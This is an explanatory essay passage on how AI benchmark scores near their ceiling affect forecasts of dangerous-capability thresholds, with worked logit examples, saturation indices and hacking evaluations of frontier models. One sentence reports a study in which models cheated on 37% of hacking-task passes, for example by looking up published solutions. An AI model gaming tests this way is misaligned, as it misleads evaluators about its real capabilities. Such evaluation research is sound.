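Epoch AI's inclusion rules take account of this. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter the general index, and at least two between 5% and 95% to enter an index of a single field, such as mathematics. Limits like these make sense because, under the formula for information, a score of 90% carries 36% as much information as a score of 50%, and a score of 95% carries 19% as much.

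In June 2026, Epoch AI applied a modified version of the method to a dangerous capability. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, to judge Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and concluded that the model was a major advance in that skill. Combining tests gives a wider dynamic range than any single test has, but only while some of the tests are still hard for the best models.

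When Ho and colleagues fitted their model, few systems did well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the scores lay on the flat part of the curve near zero. They thought this had probably led them to overestimate the difficulty of those benchmarks. Such errors can also affect the index values of the strongest models, which are measured mainly by the hardest benchmarks.

The published intervals are wider at the top of the scale. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5 and about 149 to 151 for the older GPT-5.1. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at 150 points, which narrows the intervals of nearby models however good or bad the tests are.

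### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear and says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The numbers are arbitrary, since Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience. This doesn't affect whether equal jumps are equal, just as temperature changes that are equal in Celsius are also equal in Fahrenheit.

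In August 2026, Gregory Lewis objected that the scale's equal steps are a convention, just as its zero is. The statistical model assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from being shifted or stretched, and uses that curve to turn scores into distances. Lewis compares this with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by convention. A different curve would give different distances for the same scores. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve of any shape, the data would determine only the order of the AI models.

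A check by Ho and colleagues supports the objection. They replaced the logistic S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-curve 86.4%. Two other measures of fit favoured the S-curve, but the two models did about equally well in cross-validation, where each had to predict held-back results. Yet on the straight line, going from 90% to 95% takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 55%, while on the S-curve it takes almost four times as much.

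If every task has the same slope, logits have a concrete meaning, because an extra logit multiplies a model's odds of success by the same amount on every task. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested for equal slopes and rejected them on all eight of their benchmarks. Even with equal slopes, a logit would measure success at test questions, and Lewis points out that the relationship between that success and the ability people care about could take almost any shape. For example, a model that doubles its odds of answering virology questions correctly need not become twice as useful to someone making a weapon.

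Lewis thinks the choice of curve mostly affects fine detail and worries more that benchmarks change along with the models. The index shows progress speeding up in 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared, but many new tests of reasoning and coding came out around the same time. By Lewis's calculation, benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier ones. Some of the apparent acceleration might therefore come from the new tests, and the index can't separate that effect from a real speedup without relying on the assumed curve.

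This objection doesn't change the order of models, as long as the differences in their scores are larger than chance would produce. Tests also still discriminate less near the ceiling, but the argument for this has to change, because a standard error in logits depends on the scale. Two models that are 3 and 4 logits above the difficulty of the equal-difficulty suite have expected scores of 95.3% and 98.2%. That gap is only 1.2 times its standard error, so a single run could easily show a tie or put them in the wrong order. On 100 tasks that are 3.5 logits harder, the same models would score about 38% and 62%, a gap 3.6 times its standard error. Only the harder tasks separate the two models reliably, and this is true whatever scale is used for ability.

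Exact distances, including the 1.0 logits of error at 99% and the extra logit over which the mixed suite remains informative, are correct only if the logistic curve is, and data near the ceiling are rarely enough to tell. Psychometricians also use an S-curve taken from the normal distribution. Suitably scaled, it never differs from the logistic curve by more than about one percentage point. Both curves put a score of 90% about 2.2 logits above the difficulty of the tasks, but the logistic curve puts 99.9% at 6.9 logits and the normal curve puts it at 5.3.

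## Forecasting when a model will reach a score near the ceiling

Suppose a developer has set a threshold of 95% on a suite of 100 equally hard tasks. Its best model six months ago scored 73%, and its newest one scores 88%. The obvious forecast is a straight line, rising 2.5 points a month, which would reach 95% in 2.8 months and 99% in 4.4 months.

On the logistic curve, the rise from 73% to 88% corresponds to a rise in ability from 1 to 2 logits, and a score of 95% requires 2.94. If ability keeps rising by one logit every six months, the developer's models will reach 95% in 5.7 months and 99% in 15.6. The straight-line forecast can't stay accurate for long, because it passes 100% in under five months.

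The S-curve forecast still depends on the threshold score marking the dangerous capability, on ability continuing its current trend, and on the forecaster knowing the effective ceiling and the shape of the curve near the top. Any of these assumptions can be wrong at any score, but errors about the curve's shape or the ceiling distort the forecast far more near the top.

### Whether the score marks the capability

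Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that tests can measure when a model reaches a capability threshold, as long as the testers work hard enough to draw out what the model can do.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, arguing that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. They try to derive better ones from expected harm, which they calculate as the number of attacks per year times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from each success. They use test scores only as proxies for how much a model changes those numbers. For hacking, they offer only an illustrative calculation, and they chose many of its inputs themselves. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any numerical threshold. If nobody can say how much risk goes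 with a score of 95%, predicting when a model will reach 95% doesn't establish when it will become dangerous.

Gaps in the tests can also make a crossing show up late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat testing as a search for the highest level of danger a model will demonstrate, which is only a lower bound on the true level. In the simplest version of their model, the chance that the tests have detected a crossing is

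1 − e^(−sensitivity × distance past the threshold),

where sensitivity reflects how well the tests cover the levels above the threshold. With a sensitivity of 1, the tests catch a model that is one unit past the threshold 63% of the time, and models overshoot by one unit on average before detection. With a sensitivity of 0.25, the tests catch that model 22% of the time, and the average overshoot is four units. The model puts all danger on a single scale, which is a big simplification, but it does show why a suite with few tasks above the line is a poor alarm.

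A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by predicting the developer's decision instead of the capability. If the developer has promised stronger safeguards at 95%, the date of that score matters for planning whether or not the model becomes dangerous at that point. There is little evidence on how well people forecast such decisions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly junior and many with some background in AI. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats from medium to high in 2025, which it did. They gave a 60% chance to an increase for hacking and 65% to one for model autonomy, and both happened. Three questions are too few to measure how well the group forecasts. But many participants had doubted that models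 could give non-experts meaningful help with CBRN weapons, and no trend in test scores would have settled that.

### The shape of the curve near the top

Many curves pass through 73% and 88% and diverge only afterwards. The table compares four of them. The Gompertz curve is a lopsided S-curve that takes longer to approach its maximum than to leave its minimum.

| Curve through 73% and 88% | Months until 95% | Months until 99% |
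|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Normal | 5.0 | 12.2 |
| Logistic | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| Gompertz | 6.0 | 16.8 |

The choice of S-curve moves the forecast date for reaching 95% by only a month, which is tolerable, but it moves the date for 99% by more than four months.

Real scores are rarely enough to tell which S-curve is right. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the record scores on five benchmarks over time, using seven to ten points per fit. It compares the fits by AIC, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better fits. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the AIC was 16.7 for the logistic curve, 16.8 for the Gompertz and 29.6 for the straight line. The straight line therefore fits clearly worse there, but the two S-curves fit about equally well. On two sets of mathematics problems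 the straight line fitted best, although it must eventually fail because scores can't rise past the maximum.

Variation in task difficulty makes forecasting harder than the choice of formula does. The last few points on a real suite depend on its hardest tasks, which earlier models almost always failed, so the forecaster has little idea how hard they are. Suppose seven of the 100 tasks are five logits harder than the rest. Models that took six months to go from 73% to 88% would then need another 7.8 months to reach 95%, instead of the 5.7 they would need if all tasks were equally hard, and a forecaster could hardly have predicted the delay from the earlier scores.

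### How much the ceiling matters

If some tasks are broken and no model can pass them, the ability needed to reach a threshold score is

ability needed = ln(threshold score ÷ (effective ceiling − threshold score)).

As the ceiling falls towards the threshold score, the fraction's denominator approaches zero and the ability needed to reach the threshold goes to infinity. The table shows how long various flaws would delay crossing each of two thresholds if ability keeps rising one logit every six months.

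| Effective ceiling | Ability needed for 95% | Delay at a 95% line | Delay at a 50% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.94 logits | none | none |
| 99% | 3.17 logits | 1.3 months | 4 days |
| 98% | 3.46 logits | 3.1 months | 7 days |
| 97% | 3.86 logits | 5.5 months | 11 days |
| 96% | 4.55 logits | 9.7 months | 15 days |
| 94% | unreachable | forever | 23 days |

If 3% of tasks are broken, the forecast date for crossing the 95% line is five and a half months later, a delay about as long as the whole original forecast, while the date for the 50% line is eleven days later. If 6% are broken, no model can cross the 95% line, however able it is, so a developer relying on that line would never be alerted.

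These delays assume that the forecaster knows the models' true abilities. Someone who sees only scores of 73% and 88%, and then learns of the 3% flaw, should also raise their estimates of those abilities. Refitting the curve gives 8.0 months instead of 5.7, so ignoring the flaw makes this person's forecast about 2.3 months too early.

Estimates of real ceilings are often off by more than 3%, as with SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 real software problems. Epoch AI puts the suite's error rate at between 5% and 10%, which implies an effective ceiling between 90% and 95%. A ceiling of 95% would delay a score of 90% by about four months compared with a perfect suite, and a ceiling of 90% would put that score out of reach. Epoch AI also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in its own runs. That figure is useful only as a lower limit on the ceiling, and Anthropic's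 Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026.

Estimating the ceiling from the trend in scores is no safer. Krakauer's best fits put it at 92% for GPQA Diamond, 94% for the general-knowledge test MMLU and an impossible 104% for the programming test HumanEval. Chavez's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model of that name scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic had announced the model a week before the date on Krakauer's paper, whose data ended in December 2025. A forecast based on the fitted 92% ceiling would therefore have ruled out a score of 94% after a model had already exceeded it.

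A developer can correct a faulty benchmark by checking the answer keys and repairing or removing the broken tasks. This is a small burden compared with a delay of several months. A high score from a model is a poor substitute for the check, because a model that saw a faulty key in training can reproduce its wrong answers and score above the effective ceiling.

### Whether ability keeps its trend

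Ho and colleagues estimate that the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. With the same relative uncertainty, the 5.7 months in the example would become a range of 4.7 to 6.9 months, which would be precise enough for most planning.

But when Ho and colleagues allowed for one break in the trend, they found that growth sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Someone who extended the trend in September 2024, just before models trained to reason at length appeared, would have somewhat underestimated the following year's progress. In the example, a 1.95-fold speed-up would cut the wait for 95% from 5.7 months to 2.9, and the wait for 99% from 15.6 months to 8.0.

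The forecaster might not notice in time that the pace has doubled. In simulations with realistic noise, Ho and colleagues needed two to three months of data to detect a doubling, and by then the developer's models would be at or near 95%. Their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers can therefore train models on huge numbers of problems. A computer can also easily check whether an exploit works, so hacking scores may be prone to similar jumps. Most laboratory troubleshooting can't be checked this way, so a steady trend is a safer assumption there.

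A change in the pace of progress throws off forecasts for any threshold, high or low, so this objection isn't specific to thresholds near the ceiling. However, high thresholds are further away than they look. Going from 88% to 99% takes a gain of 2.6 logits, the same as going from 50% to 93%, and a trend has more time to change over a longer distance.

### From an error in ability to an error in dates

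Dividing an error in ability by the rate of progress converts it into an error in dates. If ability rises by one logit every six months, the standard error of an ability estimate from 100 equally hard tasks is 0.20 logits (1.2 months) at a score of 50%, 0.46 logits (2.8 months) at 95% and 1.0 logits (6 months) at 99%.

A forecast has a larger error than a single measurement because it extends a line through several uncertain points. In the example, the central estimate is that the developer's models will reach 95% in 5.7 months, and chance alone gives that forecast a standard error of 3.8 months. For 99%, the standard error is 7.5 months. Overestimating the rate of improvement also causes a larger error than underestimating it by the same amount. If ability is rising by 1.4 logits every six months, the models will reach 95% about a month and a half earlier than forecast, but if the true rate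 is 0.6 logits, they will reach it almost four months later than forecast.

Developers now release models much faster than this. OpenAI and Anthropic together released 14 flagship models between January 1 and September 22, 2026, an average of one every 19 days, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic's gap between releases shrank from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. Across seven companies, the average gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026, according to Segreto's *The Release Clock*.

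If a company releases a model every 26 days, a forecast error of 2.8 months spans about three models. Successive models would differ by an average of only 0.14 logits, which is 1.4 percentage points near a score of 88%, while the standard error of the score is more than 3 points. The developer might know roughly which season the crossing will come in, but not which model will cross. Moving the threshold to 50% reduces the error to 1.2 months, but that is still longer than the gap between releases.

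Faster progress shrinks the error in forecast dates, because models then gain each logit in less time. But it doesn't help predict which model will reach the score if releases speed up as well.

A tester could also look at how models solve the tasks, not just whether they do. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this idea on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers selected tasks that the three best earlier models had all solved, kept only the new models' correct solutions, and had an AI judge compare pairs of solutions. They used these comparisons to predict each model's ability on harder tasks. The mean squared error was 5.3 times smaller than for a baseline that used only scores and gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. The typical error was therefore about 2.3 times smaller.

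The method adds real value to a test that would otherwise be useless, but it failed when it mattered most, as judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the baseline in four of ten periods.

### Forecasting from mid-range scores

A defender of high thresholds can reply that a forecast could rely on earlier models' scores instead of scores near the ceiling. Every model that reaches 95% had predecessors that scored in the middle of the scale, where the suite measures ability well. A developer that kept those results has a good record of ability and can extrapolate upwards from it.

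If we consider only chance errors, using earlier models' scores can improve the forecast. Suppose the developer released three models six months apart, and they scored 27%, 50% and 73%. The S-curve puts 95% 11.7 months after the third release, with a standard error of 2.9 months. That is a better forecast than the one from the models that scored 73% and 88%, although it covers twice as long a period. Adding the 88% model to the other three reduces the standard error to 2.0 months.

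In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted S-curves to the scores of thousands of downloadable models on six benchmarks. Each curve relates the computing power used in training to the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They then checked each curve against models from the following period. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

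This support is weaker than it seems because Zhang and colleagues checked the curves only over amounts of computing power that both periods shared. They tested whether a curve stays the same between periods, but not whether it can be extended beyond that range. Most of their fitted scores were also far from the ceiling. For models trained with 10^24 operations, the curves give scores between 42% and 83%.

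The bigger difficulty is that mid-range scores contain almost no information about the ceiling. Broken tasks barely affect a score of 50%, which makes a 50% threshold robust but also means that a developer can't use scores around 50% to estimate how many tasks are broken. Even with an excellent mid-range record, a forecast of when a model will reach 95% could be wrong by five months. Developers can use mid-range scores to forecast well when a model will cross a high threshold if someone has checked the answer keys separately and the hardest tasks aren't much harder than the rest. Unless both conditions hold, mid-range scores are a good basis for forecasting the model's ability but a poor one for forecasting its score.

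### How forecasts of high scores turned out

Few published forecasts concern scores near a ceiling. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed ones. It compared six methods by fitting each to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The typical error for the best models' scores ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the method. Some trials involved predicting scores only two months ahead.

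For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose a method with a typical error of 9.5 points. It uses a straight line to predict Elo from release date, then an S-curve to predict the benchmark score from Elo. Elo is a rating based on users' votes between pairs of models. They assumed a ceiling of 100% for both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a suite of hacking competition tasks, and estimated when the best systems would reach 90%.

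Rathod (2026) reports the scores that settled both forecasts, taken from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out on April 7, 2026.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for January 2026 | 87% | 66% |
| Best score at the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 82% |
| Forecast date for 90% | March 2026 | December 2026 |
| 95% interval for that date | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
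| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7, 2026 | 93.9% | 100% |

The forecast date for SWE-bench Verified looks very accurate, but the predicted path to it was wrong. Scores were six points below the forecast at the end of 2025, then rose 13 points in just over three months. On Cybench, models passed 90% at least eight months before the central estimate, at the early edge of the interval. Pimpale and colleagues had been more uncertain about how late the crossings might come than about how early. They had also warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too cautious.

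Human forecasters made similar errors. The 421 participants in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025. Smaller groups answered the same questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows forecasts of 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, from 12 people, and 70.3% for Cybench, from eight. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the project's *AI 2027* scenario also overshot, with a forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

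The record on SWE-bench Verified was already about 72%, past the steepest part of a logistic curve, when some survey participants predicted a rapid climb because scores were on the "steep part of the s-curve". Percentage points also make the survey's error on this benchmark look smaller than it was. On the logistic scale of ability, the survey was 0.55 logits too high on SWE-bench Verified and 1.03 too low on Cybench. The Cybench error is nearly three times the SWE-bench Verified error in percentage points but less than twice as large in logits.

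Waiting for more data wouldn't have helped much. During 2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 71.7% to 80.9%, a gain of about 0.5 logits. A forecaster who extended that rate from the end of the year, using the S-curve and a ceiling of 100%, would have predicted a score of 90% in mid-2027, more than a year too late.

The size of the departure from that trend depends on the benchmark's ceiling. The rise from 80.9% to 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified is a gain of 1.3 logits if all the tasks are sound, but 2.7 logits if the effective ceiling is 95%.

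## What passing a saturated test shows about the next step

Once a model has passed a threshold score, its developer needs to know how far the model is from the next threshold, for example how far a model at OpenAI's High level is from the Critical level. A score near the benchmark's ceiling helps little with this, because a model just past the first threshold and one far past it get almost the same score.

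### What counts as saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated only if the top models' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences, and are also near the highest score that any model seems able to get. People often use the term more loosely, for any test on which models do very well.

Saturation and human-level performance are different thresholds. On SecureBio's virology test, Astra scores 56%, about two and a half times the experts' average, which still leaves plenty of room for better models to score higher. Conversely, a test on which experts score 99% could saturate while every model still scored slightly below them.

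Models' scores can also bunch together well below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. In conference slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, where models were stuck until new methods separated them again. A stagnated test can register the next advance because it still contains tasks that better models could solve, whereas a saturated test has hardly any such tasks left.

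To tell stagnation from saturation, a tester has to know where the ceiling is. Because reliable estimates of ceilings are rare, Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead. The second condition, that the top models score close to the ceiling, then rules out almost nothing, since a tight group of top models is always close to the best score so far.

### A saturation index for 60 benchmarks

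Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

index = e^(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²).

The gap is the difference between the best score and the fifth-best. Its standard error is

√[(best × (1 − best) + fifth × (1 − fifth)) ÷ effective number of tasks].

By default, the effective number of tasks is the square root of the actual number. The researchers chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and rarely count as saturated. They classify an index of at least 0.7 as high and one of at least 0.9 as very high.

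The adjustment greatly affects the index. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a suite of 400 tasks and the fifth-best scores 93%. By default, the 400 tasks count as 20, so the standard error of the gap is 7.5 points and the index is 0.93, which is very high. If all 400 tasks count, the standard error is 1.7 points and the index is 0.24, which is low. The label "low" is misleading here because the models are indistinguishable in both cases by the first condition of the definition. Even with all 400 tasks, the gap is only 1.2 standard errors, and the usual test for a real difference, which the study also uses, requires 1.96.

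Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, including 14 with a very high one. Some of the 29 reflect stalled progress rather than scores near the maximum. On LiveBench, a regularly updated general test, the top five models scored within about one point of each other at roughly 79%, giving an index of 0.99. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, had a lower index of 0.92, although its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The count also depends on the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number of tasks, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% kept the same label.

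Age and size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues considered all the benchmarks' properties together. The trend with age alone is weak. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed target. Older benchmarks may also be more saturated because people wrote them to challenge much weaker models. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but some of that relationship is automatic because the formula for saturation includes the number of tasks.

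Keeping the test questions private did not seem to prevent saturation, but the study included only four private benchmarks and could easily have missed a real benefit. Privacy can stop models from memorising answers, but a private test will still saturate if models improve enough at the skill it measures. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age. That is mildly encouraging for tests of dangerous capabilities, which experts mostly write, although none of the 60 benchmarks was designed to test hacking or biological weapons capabilities.

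### Why a perfect score gives only a lower bound

A perfect test score is what statisticians call a censored observation, one that shows only that a value lies beyond some limit. Similarly, when a medical study ends after five years, researchers know that a patient who is still alive has survived at least five years, but not how much longer the patient will live.

Suppose a model solves all 50 tasks in a suite. If its true success rate were 94%, it would do this only about 5% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is above 94%. For equally hard tasks with a slope of 1, this puts the model's ability at least 2.8 logits above the tasks' difficulty. The result sets no upper limit on ability. A model with a 99.9% success rate gets a perfect score 95% of the time, and a model that never fails always gets one, so a perfect score barely helps the tester tell the two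 apart.

Adding tasks of the same difficulty raises the lower bound slowly. With 100 successes in 100 tasks, the lower bound on the true rate is about 97%, another 0.7 logits higher. But no number of successes produces an upper bound, and the ability that best fits a perfect score is infinite. Software usually avoids an infinite estimate with a built-in assumption that extreme abilities are rare, so its estimate for a model with a perfect score comes mostly from that assumption.

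Unlike a perfect score, a near-perfect score includes failures that can set an upper limit on the estimate of a model's ability. But that limit may depend on a single failure, and it disappears if the failed task turns out to be broken. Testers should therefore treat a near-perfect score as censored, like a perfect one, unless someone has checked that the failures are real.

Passing a saturated test sets a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model passed without cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 37% of the passes by 22 models on a set of hacking tasks involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions.

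### Two models with nearly the same score

Suppose two models have abilities of 4 and 7 logits, and two suites have 100 tasks each, all with a difficulty of 0 in one suite and 6 in the other.

| | Model with ability 4 | Model with ability 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, difficulty 0 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a perfect score, difficulty 0 | 16% | 91% |
| Expected score, difficulty 6 | 12% | 73% |

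The same two models differ by less than two points on the easy suite, where the weaker one would match or beat the stronger one in about one run in five. On the hard suite the gap is 61 points, about 11 times its standard error.

Suppose the next capability threshold corresponds to an ability of 6. If ability rises by one logit every six months, as in the earlier forecasts, the developer of the weaker model has about a year to prepare. The stronger model is already past the threshold, and at that pace its developer would have crossed it six months ago. Both models would score 98% or more on the easy suite.

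A perfect score on the easy suite is some evidence for the higher of the two abilities. If a tester thought them equally likely beforehand, a perfect score would raise the probability of the higher one from 50% to 85%. But if the abilities were 7 and 10, the same score would raise it only from 50% to 52%. The suite can help rule out abilities a little above its difficulty, but it barely helps distinguish between abilities higher than that.

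### From a pass to the next threshold

Passing a saturated test does not by itself show whether a model is close to the next threshold or still a long way from it, though people draw both conclusions.

Passing the suite shows only that a model's ability is above some lower bound. We can't conclude that the model is close to or already past the next threshold unless we know that the threshold isn't much higher than the suite. If the threshold is six logits above that bound, a model that has passed may still be years away. Developers can rarely show how high the threshold is, because they define thresholds in words and nobody has placed those definitions on the suite's scale. The next threshold may also require a skill that the suite doesn't test.

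To conclude that the model is far from the threshold, we need to know that the threshold is well above the level the suite tests, and we need an upper limit on the model's current ability. A saturated test can't provide that limit, so people tend to assume that a model that has just passed a test has only just become able to pass it.

That assumption is often sensible. If a developer tests every model and abilities have been rising slowly, a new model is probably not far above the last one. But this upper limit comes from the trend in earlier scores, and the new score can show that the trend has broken. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 logits, which gives a score of 88%, and one month later its successor solves all 50 tasks in a suite of the same difficulty. If ability had been rising by one logit every six months, the successor should have gained about 0.2 logits, but the perfect score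 implies a gain of at least 0.8. The developer then knows that progress has jumped but not by how much, and can no longer use the old trend as an upper limit.

### When a pass means that the task is mastered

A perfect score need not indicate a defect in the test. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral, and they write that top scores on a valid test of a clearly defined capability can reflect real mastery. A test of adding two-digit numbers, for example, has no higher level to measure.

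Some dangerous capabilities may be limited in this way. A model that solves all ten fragment-design sequences in ABC-Bench probably has that skill, and a finer scale would add little. If a developer defines its threshold as doing exactly this task, a perfect score is enough to show that the model has crossed it, and the developer should apply the safeguards.

The reply works less well for the next threshold, which by definition requires more. Passing the driving test every time doesn't show how a driver would do in a race. For a dangerous capability, the next threshold might require success against a better-defended target, in fewer attempts, or on a project with many more steps.

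Testers also have to show that a model has mastered the skill and not just the test. One way is to write new tasks of the same kind, as OpenAI did when it checked Astra's ExploitBench result on 20 more recent flaws. This is worth doing because 40 of the 60 benchmarks in the saturation study had documented problems, such as wrong answers or overlap with training data. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation worst on a test with known problems, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability has been answered. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that saturation alone doesn't make a test invalid but does make small score differences weaker evidence of real differences in capability.

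### Which hacking tests ran out of hard tasks

Hacking is a good field for checking this reasoning because testers have had to replace saturated suites with harder ones several times. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Slater said that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in this claim, but published scores from the following spring also support it.

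In its June 2026 review of Claude Mythos Preview, Epoch AI judged that the model had essentially saturated two widely used suites, Cybench and CyberGym. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 past software flaws, about 5% of which have descriptions too vague to identify them. That puts its effective ceiling near 95%, and Epoch AI suspected the true ceiling was lower still. Mythos Preview also saturated Anthropic's own suite of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), succeeding on every contract tested.

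OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and Epoch AI found two reasons for this. Many of the benchmarks were close to saturated, so they couldn't have shown a large difference between the models. Some of the comparisons also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. Sceptics wrongly argued that Anthropic was exaggerating, because the scores matched and GPT-5.5's release had not caused a disaster.

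### What harder exploit tests showed

Two new suites, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were not yet saturated, and the April version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored far apart on them, as the two models do on the harder suite in the example above. Combining all the benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, and the one for Mythos Preview is wide, so the evidence that it was ahead of the trend is much stronger than the evidence for how far ahead it was.

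Models have less room to improve on ExploitGym than their raw scores suggest. Its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws allow the kind of attack that counts as a success, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score.

The best models still scored far below the maximum on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios from the security company Irregular. The scores were 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. Large improvements can be distinguished from small ones in this range, and here the scores support Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

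ExploitBench had extra room only until later in 2026, when Astra scored 100% on it, so it can no longer measure how much better a new model is than Astra.

Epoch AI could find no unsaturated public benchmark for discovering flaws, as opposed to exploiting known ones, so it had to use indirect evidence. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws entering public records was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, very heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that the size of the advance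 was unclear.

The uncertainty matters because OpenAI's Critical threshold includes finding unknown flaws. Harder exploit tests revealed a measurable gap within a few months where there had appeared to be a tie. Nobody had a comparable test for finding flaws, and better field data would not fully replace one, because the number of flaws people find depends on how hard they look.

### Tests on whole networks

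The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks that each require one cyber skill. Attacks on a real organisation require many linked steps, so AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports results from both. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level single-skill tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

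The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. This was weak evidence of a limit on its abilities, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test hardly measured its skill with industrial systems. Its results on the ranges were also still improving when it reached AISI's spending limit. Epoch AI notes that the April version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

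A range like this measures ability while models complete only some of the steps. AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon stop being hard enough to separate the best models, and it planned ranges with stronger protection.

AISI also uses its single-skill tasks to compare downloadable models with closed ones. In July, it reported that the downloadable model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 of these tasks as the best models released four months before it. The match held at all four difficulty levels, including expert, which makes it more convincing than a match on easy tasks alone.

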